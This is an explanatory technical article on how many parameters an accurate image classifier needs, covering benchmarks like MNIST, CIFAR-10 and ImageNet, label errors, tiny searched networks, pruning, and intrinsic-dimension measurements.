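# How Many Parameters an Accurate Image Classifier Needs, and Whether Small Models Suffice

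## What is counted as a parameter, and what counts as accurate

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, one or three per pixel, computes a score for every category, and picks the category with the highest score. Since about 2012, nearly all accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which compute these scores through successive layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers they multiply by are called weights, and the numbers they add are called biases. A training procedure starts from random values for both and adjusts them over many passes through a set of labelled pictures, until the right category usually scores highest.

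A parameter is any number in the model that is set during training and needed to run it, so weights and biases both count. A well-known digit reader of the 1990s had about 60,000 parameters, and the largest vision models now have billions. It is not obvious that accuracy requires so many. Engineers care because they want classifiers that fit on cheap chips. Other people hope that a small enough classifier would be an inspectable model, one whose computation people can follow and explain. How many parameters an accurate classifier needs depends on what we count, which pictures it must classify, and how accurate it must be on them.

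### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly measure accuracy on a few public collections of labelled pictures, each split into a training part and a test part. The last column, Chance, gives the score that random guessing would get.

| Benchmark | Image size | Classes | Training images | Images for testing | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | about 10% |
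| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| ImageNet-1k | varies, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 0.1% |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, it mixes the neat writing of Census Bureau employees with the messier writing of high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each pixel takes three numbers, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* also describes CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but ten times as many classes, with only 500 training pictures for each.

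ImageNet-1k, the hard benchmark, has between 732 and 1,300 training photographs per class and exactly 50 validation photographs per class, according to its download page. The photographs vary in height and width, as TensorFlow's catalogue entry shows, so developers crop or shrink them to a common size, very often 224 × 224. The dataset also has 100,000 test photographs, but the organisers withheld their labels, and published accuracies nearly always refer to the validation set.

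The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first-choice label is the labelled class. Older ImageNet results often give top-5 error instead, which counts an error only when the labelled class is not among the model's top five predictions. The top-5 error of the winning entry in the annual ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human at about 5%. The human figure rests on little evidence, since *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports only two expert annotators, with errors of 5.1% and 12.0%.

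### Counting the parameters in a layer

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. With d inputs and h outputs the layer has

(d + 1) × h parameters.

In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) count the parameters in a first layer that takes in a whole CIFAR-10 picture and has 512 outputs. That layer alone has 3,073 × 512, or 1,573,376, parameters.

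A convolutional layer works differently. It has a set of small filters, each a patch of weights covering perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, and it slides each filter across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. With F filters of r × r pixels, and C numbers per pixel coming in, the layer has

(r² × C + 1) × F parameters.

With 64 filters of 3 × 3 on a colour picture, a convolutional layer has 28 × 64 = 1,792 parameters, fewer than the fully connected layer by a factor of 878. The count does not depend on the picture's height or width.

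The saving comes from weight sharing, which means using the same weights at every position. An edge looks much the same in the top left corner as in the middle, so one filter can detect it in both places, while a fully connected layer would have to learn it separately at each position. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, though. If the layer pads the border so that its filters visit all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 picture, each of its 1,728 weights is used in 1,024 multiplications. That is about 1.77 million multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each), against 1.57 million in the fully connected layer. The layer also outputs 65,536 numbers against 512, and the device has to hold them in working space, called activation memory, while it computes the next layer. A layer with very few parameters can therefore still be slow and need a lot of activation memory.

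The same is true of a complete network. The *LeNet* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning counts the parameters in a lightly modernised version of the digit reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. Between the convolutions, the network averages 2 × 2 blocks of values, which adds no parameters.

| Layer | Output values | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
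| 5 × 5 convolution, 6 filters | 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 | 156 | 117,600 |
| 5 × 5 convolution, 16 filters | 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 | 2,416 | 240,000 |
| Fully connected, 400 to 120 | 120 | 48,120 | 48,000 |
| Fully connected, 120 to 84 | 84 | 10,164 | 10,080 |
| Fully connected, 84 to 10 | 10 | 850 | 840 |
| Total | | 61,706 | 416,520 |

The two convolutions have 4% of the parameters but do 86% of the arithmetic. The first layer has the fewest parameters and the largest output. The last row before the total is the classification head, which turns a feature vector into one score per class. It is small here only because there are ten classes rather than a thousand.

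The same textbook compares LeNet with a plain fully connected network of 203,530 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. LeNet is smaller and more accurate, at 88–90% against about 87%, but it does twice the arithmetic. A leaderboard at e2eml.school ranks classifiers by parameter count, on the common argument that a smaller model will probably be "cheaper to store, run, distribute, and maintain". The argument holds for storing and distributing a model, but LeNet is a counterexample for running one.

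Dive into Deep Learning also tests where LeNet's advantage comes from by scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same fixed order and training again. The scrambling makes no difference to a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel. LeNet's accuracy drops from nearly 90% to 85–86%, slightly below the fully connected network's. LeNet needs few parameters because its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, so a small parameter count partly reflects what the designer already knew about pictures.

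### Weights, degrees of freedom and bits

The 61,706 above counts stored weights and biases, which is what people usually mean by the size of a network. This count can differ widely from the network's degrees of freedom, the number of values that training can vary independently. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) expresses the distinction with a short list of numbers v, which training adjusts, and a fixed rule ω, which expands v into the full list of weights that the network uses. For a small convolution, v might be (a, b) and the expanded list (a, b, a, b, a, b), so two free coefficients are each used three times. People conventionally count such a convolution as having two parameters.

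But the rule can be anything. For example, one could multiply a list of 1,000 trained numbers by a fixed random matrix to fill in all 61,706 weights of LeNet. The network would then have 1,000 degrees of freedom, although nearly every weight in it would be different. It would be small to store, since the 1,000 numbers and the seed of the random generator are enough to rebuild it, but anyone trying to read it would still face 61,706 weights with no visible pattern.

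The remaining measure is description length, the number of bits needed to store a model so that an agreed decoder can rebuild it. LeNet at the usual 32 bits per parameter takes 1.97 million bits, or 247 kilobytes. A bit count also includes stored data other than weights. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, has no weights, and LeCun and colleagues list versions of it with MNIST error rates from 5.0% down to 0.52%. But it labels a new digit by finding the most similar training digits, so it has to keep the training pictures, which take up 47 megabytes for the full set at one byte per pixel.

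Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, pushes the point as far as it goes, with a model that has exactly one parameter, α, and can reproduce any list of numbers whatever:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x = 0, 1, 2 and so on is an item's position in the list, and τ is the number of bits of precision wanted for each item. The trigonometric formula relies on a way of storing all the data in one number. Each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written in binary to τ places, and the digits are joined into one long binary fraction. The first τ digits of that fraction give the first value. Multiplying by 2^τ shifts the digits left by τ places, and dropping the whole-number part leaves the next value at the front. Repeating this step recovers the remaining values in order.

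At four bits each, the values 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.5625 are 1101, 0100 and 1001 in binary. Joined in order, these digits form a single binary fraction equal to 0.830322265625 in decimal. Its first four binary digits give 0.8125. Multiplying the fraction by 16 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.28515625, whose first four binary digits give 0.25. Repeating the step leaves 0.5625. Boué's sine formula does the same shifting smoothly, after a change of variables, but with a larger bound on the rounding error (π/2^(τ−1), compared with 1/2^τ for the plain version).

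With suitable values of α, Boué draws animals, plays back a voice saying "Hello world" and produces pictures that resemble CIFAR-10. But α has to be very long. A thousand data points at 8 bits each need about 8,000 bits, or some 2,400 decimal digits, far more than ordinary computer number formats hold. The construction doesn't compress the data, which are all stored in the digits of α. It doesn't predict anything either. Boué encodes 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 digits, and the formula's output is random from the 96th day on. A classifier built the same way could store the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 as the 50,000 decimal digits of one number. It would make no mistakes on the training pictures but do no better than chance on new ones.

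Boué concludes that counting parameters is a doubtful way to measure complexity and that description length is a better one. This matters little for most comparisons between ordinary networks, which store their parameters at the same precision, 16 or 32 bits, so the ratio of their parameter counts is also the ratio of their sizes in bits. Counts are misleading when precision differs between models, which is now common because people shrink trained networks by lowering the precision of their parameters as well as by removing layers.

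Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and stores only the remaining weights and their positions. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero. A network at 90% sparsity needs somewhat more than a tenth of its original storage, because the positions also take up bits.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. This would shrink LeNet from 247 kilobytes to 31 without changing its parameter count, so contests for small networks need special rules for scoring quantised entries.

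Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It doesn't remove any of the student's parameters, and is meant to make the student more accurate than a network of the same size trained only on the labels.

### What "the minimum" means

Suppose a network with 61,706 parameters classifies 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The smallest network that can do this then has at most 61,706 parameters. A working model can only establish an upper bound like this one. A lower bound would require an argument that every smaller network fails, whatever its layers and weights. Failed training runs do not show this, because training may miss weights that would work. Trying every setting of the weights is also impossible, since a network with only 100 weights of 4 bits each has 2^400 settings, a number with 121 digits.

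The upper bound also depends on the accuracy required. In the results that LeCun and colleagues collected, a single fully connected layer with 785 × 10 = 7,850 parameters has a 12.0% error rate on MNIST, while LeNet-5, with about eight times as many parameters, has a 0.95% error rate. The e2eml.school leaderboard accounts for this by comparing parameter counts at a fixed accuracy of 99% for MNIST, 80% or 90% for CIFAR-10, and 80% for ImageNet.

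A network of fixed size can also become more accurate with more training data or better training settings. On MNIST, a network with 800 hidden units makes 1.6% errors when trained on the plain digits and 0.7% when the training set also contains elastically distorted copies. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky reports 18% test error for a convolutional network without data augmentation and 11% with it. Jasper Snoek reduced the 18% error to 15% with the same architecture and no extra data, by searching more systematically for good training settings. The architecture was therefore already large enough for 85% accuracy when it was getting 82%.

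Preprocessing can also reduce errors without adding to the parameter count. A network with 300 hidden units misclassifies 4.7% of raw MNIST digits, but 1.6% when a separate program straightens them first. Small parameter counts are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, or between groups with different data and different amounts of computing for tuning. A new record may come more from better training than from a better design.

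### Wrong labels in ImageNet

Top-1 accuracy measures agreement with the labels, and many ImageNet labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from models. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the thousand classes. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier. Others took research to identify. The team traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it shows a sidewinder.

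A viewer who always named something that is really in the picture would therefore score at most about 88% by the original labels, and less in practice, since only one object in a picture with several earns credit. The best models score higher than that. On the 48,114 images that contain a valid class, EVA-02, the strongest model in the comparison, scores 91.33% by the original labels and 91.38% by the new ones. It is right about 97% of the time where the two sets of labels agree, but on the 4,150 images where they conflict, it is right by the new labels only about a third of the time. It follows from these figures that EVA-02 gave the label the annotators rejected on at least roughly 1,370 of the conflicting images. That is far too many to be chance, so presumably the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes and the model has learned them.

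General-purpose models that did not train mainly on ImageNet's labels fit this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rises from 72.54% to 77.64% under the new labels, while none of the models trained on ImageNet labels gains more than 1.2 points. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced an earlier relabelling called ReaL, had already found that recent models' predictions were beginning to match the ReaL labels better than the original labels did. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined images for which all five human raters had picked the same replacement label. On those images, the ranking of models changed considerably, and models that did well by the original labels tended to do worse by the corrected ones.

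The true rate of label errors is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two full relabellings. The rate is 11.1% under the new one, excluding images whose annotators were unsure, and 15.7% under ReaL. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images.

How much wrong labels matter depends on the accuracy. Guo finds that ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million parameters, misclassifies a quarter of the validation images, and that 28% of those images have a wrong label. So roughly 7 of its 25 points of error may not be real mistakes, while the other 18 are. Small models mostly score in this range or below it, where a five-point difference between two of them very likely reflects a real difference in what they can recognise. Near 90%, a one-point gain may reflect only a closer fit to the labellers' habits, and the number of parameters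 needed to reach it would include those used to store these habits. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. Guo puts its wrong test labels at 0.8%, judged by the most common answer among about 50 people per image, so a score of 90% there is very close to the model's true accuracy.

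## The smallest accurate networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10

A network with 480 parameters can classify more than 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The smallest well-documented networks for CIFAR-10 reach 86% accuracy with about 11,400 parameters and 91% with about 47,000, so those counts are enough for 80% and 90% respectively. Automatic searches over possible designs produced all three networks between 2018 and 2020.

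### How the searches work

*µNAS* (Liberis, Dudziak and Lane, 2020) searches for classifiers that can run on microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers with 64 kilobytes of memory or less. The search program starts by training a population of small random networks. At each step it takes a sample of the population and picks the network with the best mix of accuracy, working memory, size and amount of arithmetic. It then makes one random change to that network, such as adding a layer or removing three channels (a channel is the output of one filter), trains the result, and replaces the oldest network with it. During training, the program also prunes each network by deleting the channels with the smallest weights. Because it deletes whole channels, it doesn't need to store the positions of the remaining weights.

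The search took 1,174 steps, about a day on one graphics processor, to find the 480-parameter digit classifier. This network is 99.19% accurate, and the search found many others of similar size and accuracy. The previous best result for microcontrollers was 98.64% accuracy with 2,770 parameters.

Pruning was essential, since the same search without it found clearly worse small networks. Liberis and colleagues think this is because small networks are hard to train from scratch, whereas pruning removes many channels only after the network has learned to generalise.

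*A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) describes an ordinary four-layer convolutional network with 20,018 weights that easily passes 99% accuracy on validation digits without any search. Hobbyists have built much smaller networks, but with accuracy below 99%. Mountain, a user of a statistics forum, reports 98.2% with 702 parameters, and ENSTA-U2IS-AI's *OptuMNIST* gets 75% to 85% with 355.

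*How far can we go without convolution* (2015) reported that a typical convolutional network with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had around 3.5 million parameters. Five years later, µNAS found a network with 86.49% accuracy and about 300 times fewer parameters, and its results were still improving slowly when the search stopped.

LEMONADE, a search program from *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (2018), holds the 90% record. It starts with trivial networks and grows them. When it inserts a layer, it sets the new weights so that the network's outputs don't change, and the new network keeps what its parent learned in training. Other changes shrink the network and preserve the outputs only approximately. LEMONADE's 47,000-parameter network has 8.9% test error. Random search did nearly as well, with 10.0% error at 48,000 parameters, so most of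 the saving seems to come from the kinds of network searched and only a little from the evolution. Liberis and colleagues credit LEMONADE with about 91.77% accuracy at 10,000 parameters, but that doesn't fit LEMONADE's own results, where a network almost five times as large scores slightly less.

Work from 2026 adds results between these records but does not change the records much. HackerNoon's *How Small Can Image Classifiers Get* describes TinyVision, a one-person project with public code. *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports an automatic architecture search run on a single consumer graphics card. An appendix to *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) lists the layers of TinyCNN, a plain network, in enough detail to calculate its size.

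| Network | Accuracy | Parameters | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| µNAS, Liberis and colleagues | 99.19% | 480 | Convolutional, found by search | 1,174 search steps, pruning during training |
| Four-layer network | over 99% (validation) | 20,018 | Convolutional, designed by hand | Ordinary training |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| µNAS, Liberis and colleagues | 86.49% | 11,400 | Convolutional, found by search | 4,205 search steps (23 GPU-days), pruning during training |
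| TinyVision, HackerNoon | 87.38% | 22,110 | Four convolutional blocks | Design chosen by trial and error |
| TinyVision, HackerNoon | 88.43% | 31,150 | Four convolutional blocks | Design chosen by trial and error |
| LEMONADE | 91.1% | 47,000 | Convolutional, found by search | Search of 5 days on 16 GPUs, then retraining from scratch |
| Swarm search | 81.47% | 50,650 | Found by search | Search with a penalty on network length, early stopping |
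| TinyCNN | over 89% in all ten runs | about 86,500 | Eight convolutions, global pooling | Ordinary training |

### What the last tenths of a point cost

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) presents FlyVision, a classifier modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. Its first step compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings and sends the result down one of two paths, ON for brighter and OFF for darker. Three stages with 16, 32 and 64 channels follow. Each stage applies a 3 × 3 convolution, feeds its output back through a second convolution, and passes signals between four groups of channels. The team trained FlyVision and three conventional networks for 100 passes through the data, with nearly identical settings.

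| Network | Parameters, MNIST | MNIST accuracy | Digits wrong, of 10,000 | Parameters, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, first trained on ImageNet | 11,181,642 | 99.38% | 62 | 11,181,642 | 85.84% |
| FlyVision | 80,608 | 99.34% | 66 | 81,408 | 78.03% |
| ResNet18, from scratch | 11,181,642 | 99.22% | 78 | 11,181,642 | 83.44% |
| LeNet | 44,426 | 98.60% | 140 | 62,006 | 70.87% |
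| Fully connected | 109,386 | 97.50% | 250 | 402,250 | 52.60% |

On MNIST, FlyVision makes 74 fewer errors than LeNet with 36,182 more parameters, or about 490 extra parameters per error avoided. The better ResNet18 classifies four more digits correctly than FlyVision, but it needs another 11.1 million parameters and pretraining on ImageNet. That difference may be due to chance, because with FlyVision's 66 errors in 10,000, the uncertainty from the choice of test digits is about 0.16 percentage points either way, a range that includes both ResNet18 scores.

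The 480-parameter µNAS network gets 81 digits wrong, 59 fewer than this LeNet, which is 93 times as large. The last tenths of a percentage point of accuracy on MNIST seem to depend more on design and training than on the number of parameters.

FlyVision compares less well on CIFAR-10, where it scores below 80%, while TinyCNN, a plain network of almost the same size, scores above 89%. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the fly-inspired parts one at a time against ordinary parts of equal size, and their code is proprietary, so it is hard to say whether the fly's wiring contributes anything. Their ResNet18 is also a weak baseline on this benchmark. It scores lower than the µNAS network, which has a thousandth as many parameters, and far below the 91.25% usually quoted for ResNet-20, a related network with about 270,000 parameters. Its parameter count matches the standard ImageNet version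 of ResNet18, which shrinks a 32 × 32 picture to 8 × 8 before its first main block, and this shrinking probably explains the low score.

The number of parameters needed to improve accuracy beyond 90% is easier to see in LEMONADE's results on CIFAR-10, where hundreds of errors remain. Going from 47,000 to 190,000 parameters cuts the error from 8.9% to 5.5%, or about 420 added parameters for each additional test image classified correctly. Going on to 882,000 cuts it to 4.6%, or about 7,700 per image. With a stronger training method, going from 1.1 million to 13.1 million parameters cuts the error from 3.69% to 2.58%, or more than 100,000 per image.

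Newer designs do not always need fewer parameters. *FastBoost* (2025) presents a network with 370,000 parameters and 93.80% accuracy as unusually efficient, but in 2018 LEMONADE had already reached 94.5% with about half as many.

### A circuit of 85 neurons

Some networks are very small only when measured in neurons rather than parameters. In *Structure as Computation*, Zhou (2026) simulated the growth of brain tissue from a single stem cell, using rules inferred from mouse gene data. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 became mature neurons. Zhou used the connections between these 85 neurons as a fixed layer in a classifier, which reached 96.85% accuracy on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

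The 85-neuron network has 23 times as many trained weights for CIFAR-10 as the 11,400-parameter µNAS network, and its accuracy is much lower. A separate trained weight connects each number in the picture to each neuron, so the input projection has 3,072 × 85 = 261,120 weights. The output layer has another 850. The fixed layer between the neurons adds 85 × 85 = 7,225 weights, so the "200,400 synapses" that Zhou reports can't be a count of separate weights in the classifier.

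LeNet's first convolution is the opposite case, with 4,704 output values from only 156 parameters. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much a network stores.

The simulated tissue also probably contributes little to the accuracy. The trained parts alone form an ordinary fully connected network with 85 hidden units, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives 95–98% as the typical MNIST accuracy of such networks with a few hundred hidden units. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' fully connected network does about as well as Zhou's. Zhou reports that a randomly wired circuit of the same density did not learn as quickly, but gives no accuracies for it after training.

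### Where the savings come from

Convolution saves the most parameters. When both are trained the same way, LeNet beats the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 by 18 points with less than a sixth of the parameters. Convolution also helps in the smallest networks. Hugging Face's *Tiny MNIST Classifier* averages each digit down to 7 × 7 values and scores 92.35% with a fully connected network of 970 parameters. The convolutional µNAS network has half as many parameters and makes about a ninth as many errors.

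After the convolutions, a network has to turn its feature maps into ten scores, and large dense layers at this point can easily have more parameters than all the earlier layers combined. TinyCNN's last convolution outputs 64 maps of 6 × 6 values. Feeding all 2,304 values into a dense layer of 120 units, like LeNet's, would take 276,600 parameters, three times as many as the whole network has. TinyCNN instead uses global pooling, which averages each map to a single number, so its classification head needs only 65 × 10 = 650 parameters. However, averaging discards information about where in the picture a feature appeared.

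Pooling also helps earlier in a network. A network can shrink its maps by averaging neighbouring values, which is a form of pooling, or by applying its filters only at every second position. The TinyVision project compared two otherwise identical designs on a cat-or-dog task. The design with pooling averaged 81.61% accuracy and the other 77.38%, and their sizes differed by 320 parameters.

A third way to save parameters is to run the same layer several times. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same weights for all six layers in each group of a 28-layer network. The network performs almost exactly as before with a third of the parameters. FlyVision also reuses weights, running its feedback step twice in the second and third stages. This repetition reduces storage but not arithmetic. The larger FlyVision built for ImageNet has a third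 as many parameters as ResNet18 but does four times as many operations.

Finally, a designer can write some filters by hand. To distinguish cats from dogs, TinyVision first computes ten fixed maps of features such as edges, brightness gradients and textures. A network with 3,500 parameters then reaches 83.37% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The fixed filters have no trained parameters, but they add to the description length because a decoder needs the program that computes them. The project dropped them for CIFAR-10 and used only compact convolutions.

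### The smallest hidden layer, and what pruning leaves

Other researchers have looked for the minimum by widening a simple network until it works. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer to tell two MNIST digits apart. A network was wide enough if it reached an F1 score (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) above 0.90 and trained stably across three random starts. Telling 0 from 1 took 4 hidden units, pairs such as 5 and 6 took about 10, and telling 4 from 9 took 12 to 24. A network with h hidden units has 786h + 1 parameters, so these networks had between 3,145 and 18,865 parameters.

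The harder pairs clearly needed more units, but the unit counts are too high to be minimums. A linear model with no hidden layer and 7,850 parameters gets about 90% on all ten digits at once, and µNAS does far better with 480 parameters. Kumar also found that 12 units did better than 16 at telling 4 from 9, which suggests a problem in training.

Pruning the trained networks suggests the same. Kumar deleted the smallest weights without retraining, and most networks kept nearly all of their performance after losing 95% of their weights. For the digits 0 and 1, most showed no visible loss even at 99%, which leaves about 190 weights in a 24-unit network. This may be partly because the edges of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so many input weights rarely affect the output.

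The number of weights that survive pruning appears to reflect the size of the starting network more than the needs of the task. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) trained networks of different widths and pruned each until its accuracy had dropped by 5%. On ten-digit MNIST, a network with 23,920 weights kept 71% of them, or about 17,000, while one with 1,931,000 kept 32%, or about 620,000. On CIFAR-10, residual networks kept 53% to 55% of their weights at every width, so wider networks again ended up with more. Training apparently spreads the solution over whatever weights are available.

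The safe amount of pruning also depends on the architecture. In *Systematic Characterization of Minimal Deep Learning Architectures*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) put it at 60% for fully connected networks on MNIST and 20% for convolutional ones, which presumably have less redundancy because they share weights. On CIFAR-10 the figures fall to 40% and 5%. They also find that storing weights in 8 bits lowers the accuracy of convolutional networks on MNIST by 0.74 points. A loss of that size would push the 480-parameter network below 99%, although Liberis and colleagues saw no loss from 8-bit storage in their tests. Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures need some caution, because they give 3 million parameters as the minimum for a convolutional design that, as they describe it, can have at most about 289,000.

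Parameters that look redundant on clean digits can still be useful on damaged ones. Kumar blanked out a random 7 × 7 patch in pictures of 4s and 9s. The F1 score rose from 0.847 with 24 hidden units to 0.860 with 48, which added about 18,900 parameters, but only to 0.862 with 64. The 64-unit network also did better than the 24-unit one at every level of random noise. These networks were unpruned, so it remains open whether a wide network can keep its resistance to damage after pruning.

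## Training in a random subspace: how many degrees of freedom a task needs

The number of weights that survive pruning depends on the network's original size, so it is a poor measure of what the task requires. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) instead kept the whole network and limited its degrees of freedom. A LeNet with 44,426 parameters needed only 290 degrees of freedom to reach about 89% accuracy on MNIST.

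### How the method works

Ordinary training adjusts all D weights of a network separately. Li and colleagues instead write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ is the list of D weights, and θ₀ is a list of their ordinary random starting values. P is a D-by-d table of random numbers, and w is a list of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than D. The program draws θ₀ and P once and never changes them. Training adjusts only w, which starts at zero, so the network begins at θ₀. At each step, the program calculates how the error would change with each of the D weights, as in ordinary training, and then uses P to convert this into changes to the d numbers in w.

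Each number in w moves all the weights at once, in the random direction given by its column of P. If d is 2, the network can only reach points on a plane through θ₀ in the D-dimensional space of weights. A larger d gives a flat region with more dimensions, called a random subspace. The experimenters train with larger and larger values of d until the network reaches a chosen share of the accuracy of ordinary training, called the baseline. The smallest d that reaches this share is the intrinsic dimension.

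A toy problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100 shows why this works. The first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Each group's weights can change in 99 independent ways without changing their sum, so the solutions form a flat set with 10 × 99 = 990 dimensions. Training only has to get the remaining 1,000 − 990 = 10 dimensions right.

When the weights are restricted to a random subspace, the sum of each group becomes a fixed number, set by θ₀, plus a weighted total of the d numbers in w. The ten requirements are then ten linear equations with d unknowns. Ten random linear equations almost always have a solution when there are at least ten unknowns, and almost never when there are fewer. When Li and colleagues ran the experiment, solutions did first appear at d = 10.

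Real classifiers have no exact equations to satisfy, so Li and colleagues chose to count a network as a solution if it reached 90% of the baseline accuracy. They also tried 100%, but the number of dimensions needed, d, varied widely because small changes in accuracy near the baseline change d a lot. Matching a very well-tuned baseline could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights.

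### The measurements

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension at 90% of baseline | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 200 | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |

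The ImageNet figure is only a lower limit. SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, reaches 55.5% top-1 accuracy with ordinary training, so it had to reach about 50% in the subspace. With 500,000 dimensions it reached 34.34%. Each run took six or seven days on four graphics processors. Written out in full, P would have had more than 600 billion entries, and the team had to use a mathematical shortcut that multiplies by such a table without storing it. (These figures describe a network and its task, whereas *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) uses the same term for the number of variables needed to describe the pictures themselves, which it puts at 26 to 43 for ImageNet.)

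LeNet needs fewer dimensions than a fully connected network on both of the smaller benchmarks. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed LeNet's small filters and weight sharing separately and measured how many dimensions each version needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

| Version of LeNet | MNIST, 90% accuracy | CIFAR-10, 45% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 290 | 1,000 |
| Small filters, no sharing | 600 | 2,750 |
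| Sharing, filters as large as the picture | 425 | 2,500 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 35,000 |

Both features help, and together they reduce the number of dimensions needed on photographs by a factor of 35. Convolution therefore reduces the degrees of freedom needed as well as the number of stored weights.

The method also compresses networks. Storing the fully connected MNIST classifier as 750 numbers and the random seeds for θ₀ and P takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with 0.8 megabytes for all its weights. The intrinsic dimension therefore gives an upper bound on the network's description length, and other researchers use such bounds to prove guarantees about accuracy on new images.

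### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

If the intrinsic dimension measures how hard a task is for a given network, it should rise when the task gets harder. Li and colleagues tested this by scrambling MNIST's pixels in the same fixed way that lowers LeNet's accuracy on clothing pictures. The fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, as expected, but LeNet needed 1,400 instead of 290, nearly twice as many as the fully connected network.

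A second control replaced the labels with random ones, so a digit's shape no longer helped to predict its label and the network could only memorise the 50,000 training examples. For this test, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training pictures. A fully connected network with 959,610 parameters needed 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per label, compared with about 750 dimensions for the true labels. Memorising the random labels therefore took about 250 times as many degrees of freedom as learning what digits look like.

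The network needed fewer dimensions per label as the number of random labels grew. It needed 90,000 dimensions to memorise 5,000 labels, or 18 per label, and 130,000 to memorise 25,000. The additional 20,000 labels therefore required only 2 dimensions each, and the last 25,000 required 2.4 each. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns some shared mechanism for memorising and then reuses it.

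These figures also show how loose the bound on description length can be. A random choice among ten labels contains about 3.3 bits of information, while the 3.8 numbers stored per label take up 122 bits at 32 bits each. The stored description is therefore more than 35 times longer than the list of labels it reproduces, although fewer bits per number might well have been enough.

### Why a larger network needs hardly any more

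Li and colleagues repeated the MNIST measurement on 20 fully connected networks, with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise.

The toy problem suggests an explanation. If each group had 200 weights instead of 100, there would be 2,000 weights but still only ten requirements, so the set of solutions would grow from 990 dimensions to 1,990. Every extra weight would add one more way to change a solution without spoiling it. If extra weights in a real network are redundant in the same sense, the number of dimensions that training has to get right stays nearly constant as the network grows. Larger networks may be easier to train because solutions occupy more of the available directions.

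On CIFAR-10, how much the intrinsic dimension varies with network size depends on the accuracy target. Across fully connected networks whose sizes differed 12-fold, it varied fivefold when the target was 90% of each network's own baseline, which was higher for larger networks. When the target was 50% accuracy for every network, it varied only 1.5-fold.

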